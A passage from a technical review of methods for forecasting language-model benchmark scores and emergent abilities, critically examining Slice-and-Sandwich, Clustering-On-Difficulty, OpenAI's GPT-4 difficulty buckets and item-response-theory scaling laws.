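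With ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared errors, fitting two polynomials of the same degree and averaging them gives exactly the same result as averaging the data and fitting one polynomial. If Wu and Lo had used degree 5 for both the easy and hard groups, instead of degree 2 for one and degree 5 for the other, they could have fitted a single curve to the average of the two groups' mean scores without changing the forecast.

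The split matters only because the degrees differ. Before conversion to accuracy, the forecast is

(F₅[E] + F₂[H]) / 2 = F₂[(E + H) / 2] + (F₅[E] − F₂[E]) / 2

The first term on the right is a quadratic fitted to the average of the two groups. If that average is flat below the threshold, as the theory of offsetting trends implies, the quadratic predicts no change. Any forecast rise then comes from the second term, which measures how far the degree-5 curve for the easy questions departs from a quadratic.

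The objection that the method assumes the rise it predicts is correct for the hard questions, but not necessarily for the combined forecast. A quadratic fitted to a U-shaped curve must turn upwards, and it climbs faster and faster. Suppose the hard group scores −0.60, −0.75 and −0.80 at three equally spaced levels of log compute. The quadratic through those points gives −0.75 at the next level and −0.60 at the one after, but the same three scores could also come from a curve that levels off at −0.80. In the combined forecast, the quadratic part of the easy group's downturn offsets the hard group's rise when the average is flat. Whether the combined curve goes up then depends on the finer bends in the easy group's curve.

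A better comparison would be a degree-5 polynomial fitted to the average Brier score of the same models, with the same conversion to accuracy. If Slice-and-Sandwich forecast accuracy better than this baseline, the improvement would come from treating easy and hard questions differently.

### How much depends on the degree of the polynomial?

A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points, so a polynomial of degree 3 is the simplest that can follow it. A polynomial of degree 4 always has an odd number of turning points. If two lie within the data, a third must lie outside, either below the smallest model or above the largest. If it lies above the largest, the forecast eventually turns downwards.

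A degree-5 polynomial can rise, fall and rise again without that extra turn, but it doesn't guarantee the final rise. If the coefficient of the highest power is negative, the forecast for easy questions will eventually fall steeply. The sign can depend on the last few models below the cut-off, where performance on easy questions is only just starting to recover.

Higher-degree fits also magnify noise. The table gives the standard error of the extrapolated curve for 31 hypothetical models, evenly spaced in log compute from 10^20.1 to 10^22.5 FLOP. The true curve is assumed to have the same degree as the fit, and scores vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.02.

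| Degree | Forecast at 10^22.75 FLOP | At 10^23 | At 10^23.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.20 |

The degree-5 forecast is worthless at ten times the cut-off, because its standard error is 1.20 and the Brier score only runs from −1 to 0. At 10^23 FLOP, averaging the easy curve with the much steadier hard curve reduces the error to about 0.12, or roughly 17 percentage points of accuracy with the conversion formula used above. If the models varied by only 0.005, the error would be about 4 points. Forecasts could therefore closely match the later scores on a few tasks, but this should happen less often the further ahead they reach.

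Wu and Lo's own robustness checks show that the method is fragile. The forecast failed when they moved the MMLU cut-off back from 10^22.5 to 10^22.3 FLOP, only 37% less compute, and kept the polynomial degree at 5. The earlier cut-off may exclude the recovery on easy questions, which may begin just before the threshold. A different degree might make the earlier forecast work, but someone forecasting before the rise would have no later scores to use in choosing the degree.

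Wu and Lo also tried Hard-Lift, a simpler variant built on the rising curve for hard questions, with no easy-question curve to offset the quadratic's built-in rise. It did worse than the sigmoid on arithmetic. This suggests that the sigmoid has some use on some tasks, perhaps because arithmetic accuracy had already begun to move slightly at scales below the cut-off.

### The threshold was an input to the forecast

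The most serious problem is that Wu and Lo chose each cut-off by eye from an accuracy curve that included the larger models they wanted to forecast. The cut-off then determined which models they fitted and which they used to rate difficulty.

When the largest models had used 10^22.5 FLOP, a forecaster would not have known that accuracy on MMLU was about to rise. Anyone who did know could have drawn a rising line from that point without looking at any questions. The tests therefore measure how well the method predicts the rise after a known starting point, and are much weaker evidence about whether it can find that point.

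The forecasts are somewhat informative about timing, because the combined curve could have stayed flat for another tenfold increase in compute, or fallen, instead of turning up just after the cut-off. The sigmoid also had the same cut-off, so hindsight didn't favour either method by giving it more models. But the method gave no warning of the rise on MMLU with an earlier cut-off, which is the closest thing to a test of advance warning, even though the threshold was only 1.6 times the compute of the cut-off.

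*From Approximation to Emergence* lists comparisons of easy and hard questions among several ways to examine an apparent jump.

*From Approximation to Emergence* also suggests changing the prompts, removing worked examples and looking for measures inside the model that change before the visible jump, all as checks on a jump that researchers have already seen. Splitting the questions may similarly help explain a jump afterwards, even if it gives little warning.

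A fixed rule would remove the need to judge by eye when a task emerges. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which studies the order in which models acquire tasks during training, uses two such rules. One dates a task's emergence to the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds a set level. The other uses the first checkpoint where accuracy reaches a set fraction of the model's best accuracy on the task. Only the first rule suits a forecast, because nobody knows the best accuracy until training ends.

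On MMLU, a researcher could define the rise as starting with the first model that scores above 30%. This threshold is five points above chance, almost nine times the standard deviation that Madaan and colleagues measured between training seeds. The researcher could run Slice-and-Sandwich with a series of earlier cut-offs, sorting the questions again for each one, and record the compute at which each forecast crosses 30%. If a forecast crosses at 10^22.6 FLOP and the models actually cross at 10^22.9, the error is a factor of two in compute.

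### Would it predict a rise that never comes?

Larger models improved on every task in these tests, so a method that always predicted a rise would have got every direction right. To measure false alarms, Wu and Lo would also need tasks on which accuracy stays near chance up to the largest of their 56 models. Their three contrasting tasks, ARC, HellaSwag and abstract narrative understanding, don't work for this because accuracy on them improves steadily.

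The earlier example of three models that guess at random shows how a false alarm could happen. Sorting alone gave the hardest quarter of questions scores of −0.64, −0.81 and −0.64. If the models are equally spaced in log compute, a quadratic through those scores predicts a nearly perfect −0.13 for the next model. A fourth model that guessed like the third would score −0.57. Hard-Lift would be especially prone to this error, while the full method's forecast would also depend on the easy group.

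Hard questions can also stay hard as compute increases. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) tested models on questions about images, using increasing amounts of compute to produce answers. Each of its 19,890 trajectories covers one question and one series of models. Mean accuracy was below 0.20 for 30.7% of trajectories. For these, the probability of the correct choice rose by 0.014 between the lowest and highest quarters of compute, compared with 0.239 for trajectories with mean accuracy between 0.20 and 0.90.

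Although the average change is small, the probability rose by more than 0.05 on 32.1% of the hard trajectories and fell by more than 0.05 on 27.8%. With so little overall trend, noise could determine whether a quadratic fitted to the group's average bends up or down.

This evidence is indirect, since compute spent on answering may work differently from training compute. The grouping is also biased towards flat results, because a question that went from always wrong to always right in the top quarter of configurations would have a mean accuracy of about 0.25, too high for the hard group. Still, the evidence is a reason to test the method on tasks where the hard questions may never recover.

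False alarms matter more when few flat tasks are about to improve. Suppose that 20 out of 100 flat tasks will start to rise with the next tenfold increase in compute, and a method flags 18 of those 20 but also 40 of the other 80. Only 18 of its 58 warnings, or 31%, would be right. Three successes on three rising tasks are too few to establish the share of rises that a method detects, because a method that detects only 37% of them would still succeed on all three about one time in twenty.

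## Does clustering questions by their scaling curves improve predictions?

Clustering-On-Difficulty, a method from ByteDance's Seed team, groups questions whose pass rates rise in a similar way as models get larger, rather than sorting them by a single difficulty rating as Wu and Lo do. It then fits a curve to each group and combines the forecasts. It forecast the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model more accurately than curves fitted to the benchmark averages did, but much of the improvement came from adding the results of another company's model of about the same size.

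### OpenAI's difficulty buckets

OpenAI used a simpler version of this idea before it finished training GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report on the model, it describes setting aside the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 programming problems and sorting the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated pass rates with a power law in training compute:

−mean[ln(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k)

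Here α and k are constants. The smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, so it couldn't adjust the method to fit the result.

The forecast that OpenAI charted, for 23 problems in the third-easiest bucket, was very accurate. Forecasts for the other buckets were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI made no forecast for the 15 hardest problems, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and a very low one takes many samples to measure.

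Forecasting the mean logarithm of pass rates also differs from forecasting accuracy. A model with pass rates of 0.90 and 0.01 on two problems has an average pass rate of 0.455, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.095. Xu and colleagues, who developed Clustering-On-Difficulty, object that OpenAI's approach covers only part of a benchmark and can't predict the full score.

Hu and colleagues show why it helps to separate easy problems from hard ones. They report pass rates on two HumanEval problems for models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

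| Parameters | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.004 | 0 |
| 100 million | 0.051 | 0 |
| 200 million | 0.351 | 0 |
| 500 million | 0.363 | 0.0006 |
| 900 million | 0.568 | 0.0019 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.797 | 0.0081 |

Over the last three model sizes, the pass rate on the harder problem rises 13-fold, but this accounts for less than 2% of the rise in the two problems' average. A curve fitted to the average therefore contains almost no information about the harder problem, even though further progress has to come from that problem once models have nearly mastered the easier one.

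### How Clustering-On-Difficulty works

Xu and colleagues published the method in 2025 and presented a revised version at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They trained eight small models, with 122 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same mix of text, using more of it for larger models in proportion to their size. The target model had about 68 billion parameters, which they round to 70 billion, and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. Based on their figures for compute per token, the target used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 27 times as much as the largest of the eight. All eight together used about 5% as much as the target.

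Each small model and the checkpoints saved just before and after it answer every question 100 times. The researchers average the three pass rates to reduce noise. A question's pass rates, listed in order of model size, might be (0, 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.08, 0.20, 0.55, 0.70). The method treats this list as a point in space, and two questions are similar if their points are close together.

Clustering requires repeated answers to each question at each model size. Suppose two questions both have a true pass rate of 0.5 at every size. Their measured points will typically be about 0.12 apart with 300 answers per size, but about 2.0 apart with one. The method allows a question to be at most 0.3 from the centre of its cluster, so with single answers, questions with identical true pass rates would end up in different clusters.

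The researchers group the points with a modified version of MeanShift, an algorithm that moves points step by step towards denser regions and clusters those that end up in the same place. Unlike many clustering methods, it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. After each round, the modified version removes any question that is too far from its cluster's centre and breaks up any cluster with fewer than ten questions. It then runs again on the questions without a cluster, and stops when nothing changes. At the end, 34% of the questions in BBH, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, have no cluster, compared with only 4% in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

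The distance between two questions' pass rates doesn't depend on the order of the models. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues take a cluster centred on pass rates of (0, 0, 0, 0.5), listed from the smallest model to the largest. Questions with pass rates of (0, 0, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, 0, 0, 0.5) are equally far from the centre, but the first fits the cluster better because its pass rate rises steadily with model size. The researchers considered smoothing each question's curve to deal with this, but didn't do so in their experiments.

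The paper is inconsistent about how many models' results went into the clustering. The main text says the clustering used eight smaller models and excluded the target's results. An appendix, however, describes lists of nine pass rates and derives the 0.3 limit from that number. The project trained nine models in total, including the target. The appendix may contain a slip, and the same rule with eight pass rates would give a similar limit of 0.28.

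For each cluster, the researchers fit the curve

y(C) = g + (1 − g) × e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

where g is the score from guessing, a and b control how accuracy rises with compute, and c sets the ceiling. Suppose g = 0, a = 5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, with compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOP. Accuracy is then 0.6% at 10²⁰ FLOP, 12% at 10²¹, 41% at 10²² and 66% at 10²³, and it levels off at 90%. The researchers estimate all four parameters for each cluster from only eight model sizes.

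The predictable subset consists of the clusters whose fits have *a* above 1, *b* above 0.1 and *c* between 0 and 1. These conditions exclude clusters that barely improve with compute and clusters with low ceilings. If guessing never succeeds, a *c* of 1 means a ceiling of 37%. The forecast for the subset is the average of the cluster forecasts, weighted by the number of questions in each cluster.

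The last step converts accuracy on the predictable subset into accuracy on the whole benchmark, using a smooth curve called a spline. If the subset contains a share w of the questions, then

A = w × S + (1 − w) × U

where A is accuracy on the whole benchmark, S is accuracy on the subset and U is accuracy on the remaining questions. The spline is therefore an indirect forecast of U. On BBH, the subset has 53% of the questions, so a 10-point error in U puts the benchmark forecast off by 4.7 points. On MMLU-Pro, where the subset has 94%, the same error costs only 0.6 points.

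The researchers force the spline through 0% and 100% at its two ends. A model that scores 100% on the benchmark must also score 100% on the subset, but a model could solve every question in the subset and still fail the others. Between the ends, the spline follows the scores of the small models and of one extra model, called an anchor, which is Alibaba's openly available Qwen2-72B, with 72 billion parameters.

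### An error in the theorem

Xu and colleagues support their curve with a theorem about why questions in a group should have similar difficulty. Let L be a model's loss on the correct answer to a question, so the model gives that answer with probability e^(−L). The theorem assumes that the average loss over a set of questions falls as a power law. But accuracy depends on the average of e^(−L), which is larger than e^(−average loss) unless all the losses are equal.

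If the losses have mean μ and variance σ², the standard approximation is

mean of e^(−L) ≈ e^(−μ) × (1 + σ²/2)

The correction for unequal losses is therefore e^(−μ)σ²/2, but the theorem incorrectly gives σ²/(2μ). For two questions with losses of 0.5 and 2.5, the mean loss μ is 1.5 and the variance σ² is 1.

| Calculation | Mean probability |
|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.344 |
| No correction, e^(−μ) | 0.223 |
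| Standard correction | 0.335 |
| Correction in the theorem | 0.556 |

The error seems to come from confusing probabilities with losses. The proof starts from a lemma that the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means of any positive numbers is roughly their variance divided by twice their mean. Applied to the two probabilities, the lemma gives a reasonable 0.323. But the theorem uses the mean and variance of the losses in the same formula. The earlier version of the paper describes μ and σ² as statistics of pass rates in one place and of losses in another.

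The mistake doesn't affect the forecasts, because the fitted curve leaves out the correction. The case for grouping similar questions also still holds, because leaving out the correction matters less when the losses are close. Doing so changes the mean probability by 0.001 for losses of 1.4 and 1.6, compared with 0.12 for losses of 0.5 and 2.5.

But the theorem's condition for a good approximation is also too weak. Xu and colleagues require σ² to be small relative to μ², but σ² itself has to be small. Two questions with losses of 8 and 12 meet their condition, with a ratio of 0.04, yet their mean probability is 3.8 times e^(−μ). Both probabilities are tiny, so this hardly affects current accuracy, but it matters for emergence because the question with the lower loss will probably become solvable much earlier.

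Clustering by pass rate can't separate questions that small models almost never answer correctly. Pass rates of 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by less than 0.01, but they correspond to losses of 4.6 and 9.2. If two questions still have pass rates this low on the largest of the small models, they will probably end up in the same cluster. The clusters are therefore least uniform among the hardest questions, which are the ones a forecaster most needs to put in the order that models will learn them.

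Two further assumptions are doubtful. The theorem adds a score from guessing to the probability of the right answer, which can count guessing twice. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 should score 25%, but the formula gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25, or 44%. The theorem also assumes that a model answers directly, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't properly cover questions on which models reason first. The theorem is best read as a motivation for the curve, which should be judged by how well it forecasts.

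### Forecasts for the 70-billion-parameter model

Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks: GSM8K, BBH, MMLU-Pro, MATH (competition mathematics), TriviaQA (factual questions), MBPP (short programming tasks), AGIEval (exam questions) and DROP (reading comprehension with some arithmetic). The table gives the gap between the forecast and the target's actual score, in percentage points.

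| Benchmark | Exponential curve fitted to the average | Clusters only | Full method without anchor | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.00 | 4.70 | 3.10 | 2.68 |
| MATH | 3.86 | 0.50 | 3.99 | 0.79 |
| BBH | 0.64 | 2.91 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 0.68 | 1.98 | 2.38 | 1.97 |
| MBPP | 1.75 | 0.89 | 1.59 | 2.42 |
| AGIEval | 6.00 | 5.26 | 4.98 | 1.64 |
| DROP | 4.11 | 1.08 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
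| MMLU-Pro | 3.72 | 0.57 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| Mean | 3.10 | 2.24 | 2.65 | 1.55 |
| Maximum | 6.00 | 5.26 | 4.98 | 2.68 |

The full method has half the mean error of the aggregate fit and is more accurate on six of the eight benchmarks. Its worst error is less than half as large, and reducing the worst error was one of the researchers' main aims.

The other baselines did worse than the exponential curve. A curve made of several joined power laws had a mean error of 5.17 points and missed BBH by 13.05. Extrapolating average pass rates gave a mean error of 5.02 points, although this baseline predicted pass rates rather than accuracy when the model gives its most likely answer. Forecasting the training loss first and then converting it to a score gave a mean error of 5.29 points.

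The researchers think that predicting ability from loss failed because two models with the same loss can have different abilities. At the same loss, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones on the CEval benchmark. On GSM8K, models trained with a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) did better than those whose learning rate fell during training. Du and colleagues' plots of accuracy against loss can guide predictions of when an ability will appear, but only if the training recipe stays the same.

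A curve fitted to the average score is more reliable in some cases than in others. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho found predictable scaling in only 39% of the cases they reviewed. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports using a simple aggregate law to forecast performance at up to 6.7 times the training budget.

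The eight benchmarks also aren't independent tests, since all the scores come from one target model. Even if they were, the full method's average advantage of 1.54 points over the aggregate fit would have a standard error of about 0.7. Without the anchor, the advantage is 0.45 points with a standard error of about 0.4, so it could easily be due to chance.

### How much does the anchor contribute?

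The anchor reduces the mean error from 2.65 to 1.55 points. The error falls most on MATH, from 3.99 to 0.79, and on AGIEval, from 4.98 to 1.64. The anchor makes almost no difference on MMLU-Pro, because nearly all the questions are in the predictable subset, and it increases the error on MBPP.

Qwen2-72B is useful because it is about as strong as the target. For example, it scored 88.63% on GSM8K, while the target scored 88.55%. Using Qwen2-72B's scores as the forecast, without any small models, would have given a mean error of 2.62 points and a maximum error of 5.96. That is slightly better than the aggregate fit and about as good as the full method without the anchor.

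The full method uses its anchor, Qwen2-72B, only to relate accuracy on the predictable subset to accuracy on the whole benchmark. That relation seems to vary less between models than the scores themselves. The target model scored five points lower than Qwen2-72B on MATH, yet the anchored forecast was less than one point off. When Xu and colleagues gave the anchor to the exponential baseline as an extra data point, the baseline's mean error fell only from 3.10 to 3.08.

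The anchor model, Qwen2-72B, is at the scale of the forecast, unlike the small models. Its results on the questions outside the predictable subset therefore also show how many of them a model of that strength can solve. If an ability appears somewhere between 12 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2-72B may already have it. A developer catching up with existing models can legitimately use this information, but a developer training the most capable model so far has no such anchor.

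For a forecast from small models alone, the closest comparison is between the aggregate fit, with an error of 3.10 points, and the version that uses only clusters, with an error of 2.24. The clusters-only version keeps every question in the forecast and needs neither a spline nor an anchor. It was more accurate than the aggregate fit on MATH, MBPP, AGIEval, DROP and MMLU-Pro, and less accurate on the other three benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the clusters-only version used K-means, a different clustering algorithm from the full method's, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of each step.

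The researchers also changed the method after they knew the target's scores. The earlier version by Xu and colleagues used a polynomial of degree 4 in the last step instead of a spline. Without an anchor, it had a mean error of 3.96 points and a maximum of 8.80, worse than the aggregate fit. With Qwen2-72B as the anchor, its mean error was 1.59, close to the current figure. The anchored result is therefore fairly stable across versions, but the small advantage without an anchor appeared only after the revision. An October 2025 abstract by Xu and colleagues gives a figure of 1.36%, which matches neither the 1.63% in the earlier results table nor the 1.55% in the current version.

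OpenAI's test was stricter in this respect because OpenAI fixed its predictions in advance. Clustering-On-Difficulty would be more convincing if its researchers froze every setting and then forecast a new model's performance.

### Which steps matter?

Xu and colleagues repeated the forecast with five clustering methods. "With limits" means they capped each question's distance from its cluster's centre and required about ten questions per cluster.

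| Clustering method | Mean error | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 3.06 | 8.99 |
| DBSCAN | 3.43 | 6.27 |
| MeanShift | 2.51 | 4.90 |
| K-means with limits | 2.82 | 5.56 |
| Modified MeanShift | 1.55 | 2.68 |

Forecasts using K-means or DBSCAN were no better overall than a curve fitted to the average, so dividing a benchmark into clusters is not enough to improve a forecast. The DBSCAN figures are recalculated from the individual benchmarks because the paper's summary rows don't match them.

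More compact clusters don't guarantee a better forecast. K-means with limits produced the most compact clusters on seven of the eight benchmarks and tied with modified MeanShift on MBPP, but its mean error was almost twice that of modified MeanShift. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of choosing the number of clusters. With only one target model, it's hard to tell whether modified MeanShift is better in general or just suited these eight scores.

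Filtering out the unpromising clusters also helped on average. Keeping them all raised the mean error from 1.55 to 2.61 points and the maximum from 2.68 to 5.33, though it improved the forecasts for MATH, MBPP and MMLU-Pro. Relaxing the condition on a or b alone made almost no difference. This is reassuring for a, because its value depends on the unit of compute, which makes a cut-off of 1 arbitrary. The limit on c mattered more. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5, which excludes more clusters, raised the mean error to 2.21 points.

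The formula for the curve had an even larger effect on some benchmarks. The table gives the final error on the three benchmarks for which the researchers report this test.

| Formula for each cluster | BBH | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full curve | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| No guessing term | 11.65 | 3.22 | 4.32 |
| No adjustable ceiling | 4.10 | 1.36 | 3.96 |
| Neither | 8.85 | 2.70 | 4.20 |

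Without the guessing term, the clustered forecast for BBH was far worse than the ordinary aggregate fit, which missed by only 0.64. The guessing term matters on BBH because many of its questions have only a few possible answers, so small models get some right by chance. Isolating the effect of clustering would require fitting the same four-parameter formula to both the clusters and the average. Otherwise, some of the apparent benefit of clustering could come from a better formula.

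The choice of curve for the final step also matters when the predictable subset is small. In tests from the earlier version by Xu and colleagues, the error on BBH ranged from 0.18 to 3.38 points depending on whether they used a spline or a polynomial of degree 3, 4 or 5. On MMLU-Pro, all four choices gave errors between 1.35 and 1.37 points.

Once the small models are trained, the method needs little extra compute. Xu and colleagues estimate that answering a benchmark of one million tokens 100 times takes about 0.002% of the compute used to train the 12-billion-parameter model. Using three checkpoints triples this, and testing eight benchmarks adds more, but training the small models still takes by far the most compute.

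### Other models and later training

The researchers also used clusters from their ordinary models to forecast the performance of a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters (32 billion) for each token. If the clusters reflect the questions themselves, they should be useful for a model with a different design, with no need to repeat the sampling.

On seven benchmarks, the clustered forecast had a mean error of 3.11 points, compared with 3.95 for the exponential aggregate fit. Its maximum error was slightly higher, at 8.11 compared with 7.86. The clustered forecast was better on only three benchmarks, and its lower mean depended on AGIEval, where it missed by 0.57 points and the aggregate fit missed by 7.79. On the other six benchmarks, the aggregate fit was slightly more accurate, with a mean error of 3.31 compared with 3.53. These results are weak evidence that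 the clusters carry over to other designs.

A second test covered the last stage of training, when developers often switch to higher-quality text and lower the learning rate. Xu and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another trillion tokens of such text and trained the small models further in the same proportion. Reusing the old clusters, they forecast the new scores with a mean error of 2.18 points. The largest miss was on TriviaQA, where they predicted 79.29% and the model scored 84.05%. Their forecast for MATH, 56.35%, was 3.67 points too high. The method therefore still worked fairly well after a change of training data, but they report no aggregate fit for this stage, so the test doesn't show whether clustering improved the forecasts.

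### Forecasting scores and forecasting emergence

Before clustering, the researchers remove every question that no small model ever answers correctly. They acknowledge that larger models may still come to solve these questions and that the method can't estimate when. Some of the removed questions may have a pass rate that is low but not zero. In Hu and colleagues' example, the largest model solved the harder problem 0.8% of the time. At that rate, the chance of getting 300 wrong answers in a row is about 9%.

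The sampling method makes zeros more common. At each step, the researchers let a model choose only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 70%. If a correct answer needs a token outside that set, the model will never produce it, however many samples the researchers take. Sampling from all tokens would detect more of the rare successes that could give early warning.

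The method is also less reliable when the small models have started to improve on fewer questions. Xu and colleagues report unsatisfactory results for target models of around 10 billion parameters, where the small models used for prediction would have at most about 2 billion. Models of that size still fail many questions or are only starting to solve them. Xu and colleagues recommend extrapolating each question separately in such cases, as Hu and colleagues do.

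The method is also limited to written answers. The researchers left out tests that score a model by comparing the probabilities of listed options, because these scores don't follow the pass rate. Wu and Lo's MMLU results come from such a test, so the two methods have not been compared on the same emergence threshold.

In principle, a fitted cluster curve does give a forecast of timing. If guessing never succeeds, the cluster reaches 50% accuracy at

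C = (a / (ln 2 − c))^(1/b)

provided that c is below ln 2, or about 0.69. With a higher c, the ceiling is below 50% and the cluster never gets there.

The ceiling, however, is hard to estimate from early data. With the values used earlier (a = 5, b = 0.4, c = 0.1), a cluster has a ceiling of 90% and reaches 50% at about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. A second curve with a = 4.6, b = 0.461 and c = 0.5 stays within about 0.2 percentage points of the first between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, as accuracy rises from 0.6% to 12%. But its ceiling is 61%, and it reaches 50% only at about 9.7 × 10²² FLOP, almost five times as much compute.

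Xu and colleagues measured errors in the target model's predicted final scores, but not in the predicted compute at which each cluster reaches a given accuracy. They could test the compute predictions with the models they already have, by fitting curves to the six smallest and checking the predictions against the compute at which each cluster crosses 50% accuracy among the larger ones. They could not fit a curve for questions that all six smallest models fail.

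## Can item response theory tie benchmark scores to training compute?

Clustering-On-Difficulty fits a separate curve to each group of questions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, instead puts every question and every model on one scale. Each model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the gap between them determines how likely the model is to answer correctly. If ability rises predictably with training compute, and the difficulty of each question is already known, a forecaster can extend the trend in ability and use it to predict the score on every question.

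### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The one-parameter version of the theory gives the probability of a correct answer as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

where θ is the model's ability and z the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, p is 0.5. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − z, which turns pass rates into distances on the scale. Suppose a model has pass rates of 0.50 and 0.12 on two questions. The distances are 0 and −2, so the second question is two units harder. A stronger model with a pass rate of 0.88 on the easier question should then have 0.50 on the harder one. The theory assumes that the difference in difficulty between two questions is the same for every model.

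The two-parameter version adds a discrimination d for each question:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

The pass rate rises from 12% to 88% over two units of ability when d = 2, and over eight units when d = 0.5.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers set both by convention. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination.

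In this invented example, ability is log10(FLOP) − 22, so each unit is a tenfold increase in compute. The first benchmark has three questions, each with discrimination 2, and their difficulties are 0, 2 and 4. The last column shows a second benchmark, whose three questions all have difficulty 2.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 4 | Mean accuracy | Mean if all difficulties are 2 |
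|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 10²³ | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Spreading out the difficulties turns a steep rise into a steady one, as in the earlier model of averages. Item response theory adds the shared ability. Once the forecaster knows the difficulties and discriminations, the slope and height of one line determine the whole table.

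Errors in that line have a limited effect on the forecast. Suppose a forecaster measures the ability at 10²² FLOP correctly but estimates a slope of 0.9 instead of 1. The forecast then puts the middle question's 50% point at 10^24.2 FLOP instead of 10²⁴, which is too high by a factor of 1.7. An error of one unit in the question's difficulty would put the forecast off by a factor of ten.

### Calibration and adaptive testing

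Researchers estimate difficulties and discriminations by collecting many models' answers to all the questions and looking for the values that make those answers most probable, a step called calibration. They then hold these values fixed and estimate the ability of a new model, which may need to answer only a few questions.

Adaptive testing chooses those questions one at a time. After each answer, the researchers update their estimate of the model's ability and pick the question with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would narrow the estimate:

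I = d² × p × (1 − p)

A question gives the most information about a model's ability when it discriminates well and the model has an even chance of getting it right. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

In the example, a model trained with 10²² FLOP has an ability of 0. Fifty questions of difficulty 0 would measure that ability with a standard error of 0.14, equivalent to a factor of 1.4 in compute. Fifty questions of difficulty 2 would give a standard error of 0.53, or a factor of 3.4, because the model would get nearly all of them wrong.

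### Item Response Scaling Laws

The ordinary way to extrapolate a benchmark score has two steps. Researchers fit a power law for the loss against compute, then a sigmoid for the score against the loss. Together the two curves have seven adjustable numbers for each benchmark and each series of models. Truong and colleagues, who presented Item Response Scaling Laws at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, use these formulas instead:

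θ = a × log C + b

A(C) = mean over all questions of 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

Only a and b are specific to each series of models. The question difficulties and discriminations come from calibration and stay the same for every series. On all ten benchmarks tested, ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

The method can use right-or-wrong answers, but its main version uses the probability of the correct choice. It treats each observed probability as a draw from a Beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has the formula's prediction as its mean. This Beta loss allows less error near 0 and 1 than in the middle. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.05 at a predicted probability of 0.5, it is 0.014 at 0.02.

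Probabilities carry much more information than single right-or-wrong grades. In a simulation with 100 questions and the one-parameter formula, the Beta loss recovered the difficulties almost perfectly from two simulated models, while right-or-wrong answers gave comparable accuracy only with 64 or more models. The simulated probabilities came from the same formula, with random errors of about 0.01, so the result shows how little data the method needs if the formula is correct. Real questions may not follow the formula so closely.

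Truong and colleagues' main experiment used 6,612 checkpoints of the *DataDecide* models, which cover 25 data mixtures and 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The ten multiple-choice benchmarks have 37,682 questions in total. The researchers calibrated the questions on models trained on five randomly chosen mixtures, then used 50 questions per benchmark to estimate the abilities of models trained on the other 20. They fitted curves to smaller models, extrapolated to 1 billion parameters and ranked the 20 mixtures.

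They measured success by decision accuracy, the share of pairs of mixtures that the forecast ranks correctly. They averaged the results over five random choices of calibration mixtures and compared the Beta version with ordinary fits and with item response models based on right-or-wrong answers.

| Benchmarks | Result for the Beta version |
|---|---|
| ARC Challenge, ARC Easy, MMLU | Tied with the ordinary fit to the probability of the correct choice, ahead of the other methods |
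| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | Better than the other methods |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | Found no trend useful for prediction |

These are respectable results for so few questions, but the comparison leaves out a strong, simple baseline. *DataDecide* ranked mixtures by how well models of one small size scored, without fitting a curve. At 150 million parameters, this ordered about 80% of pairs correctly on the average of the ten benchmarks. *DataDecide* also tried eight scaling-law fits, and none gave better decisions for the same compute. Beating an ordinary fit is therefore not enough to show that item response theory improves on the best available ranking.

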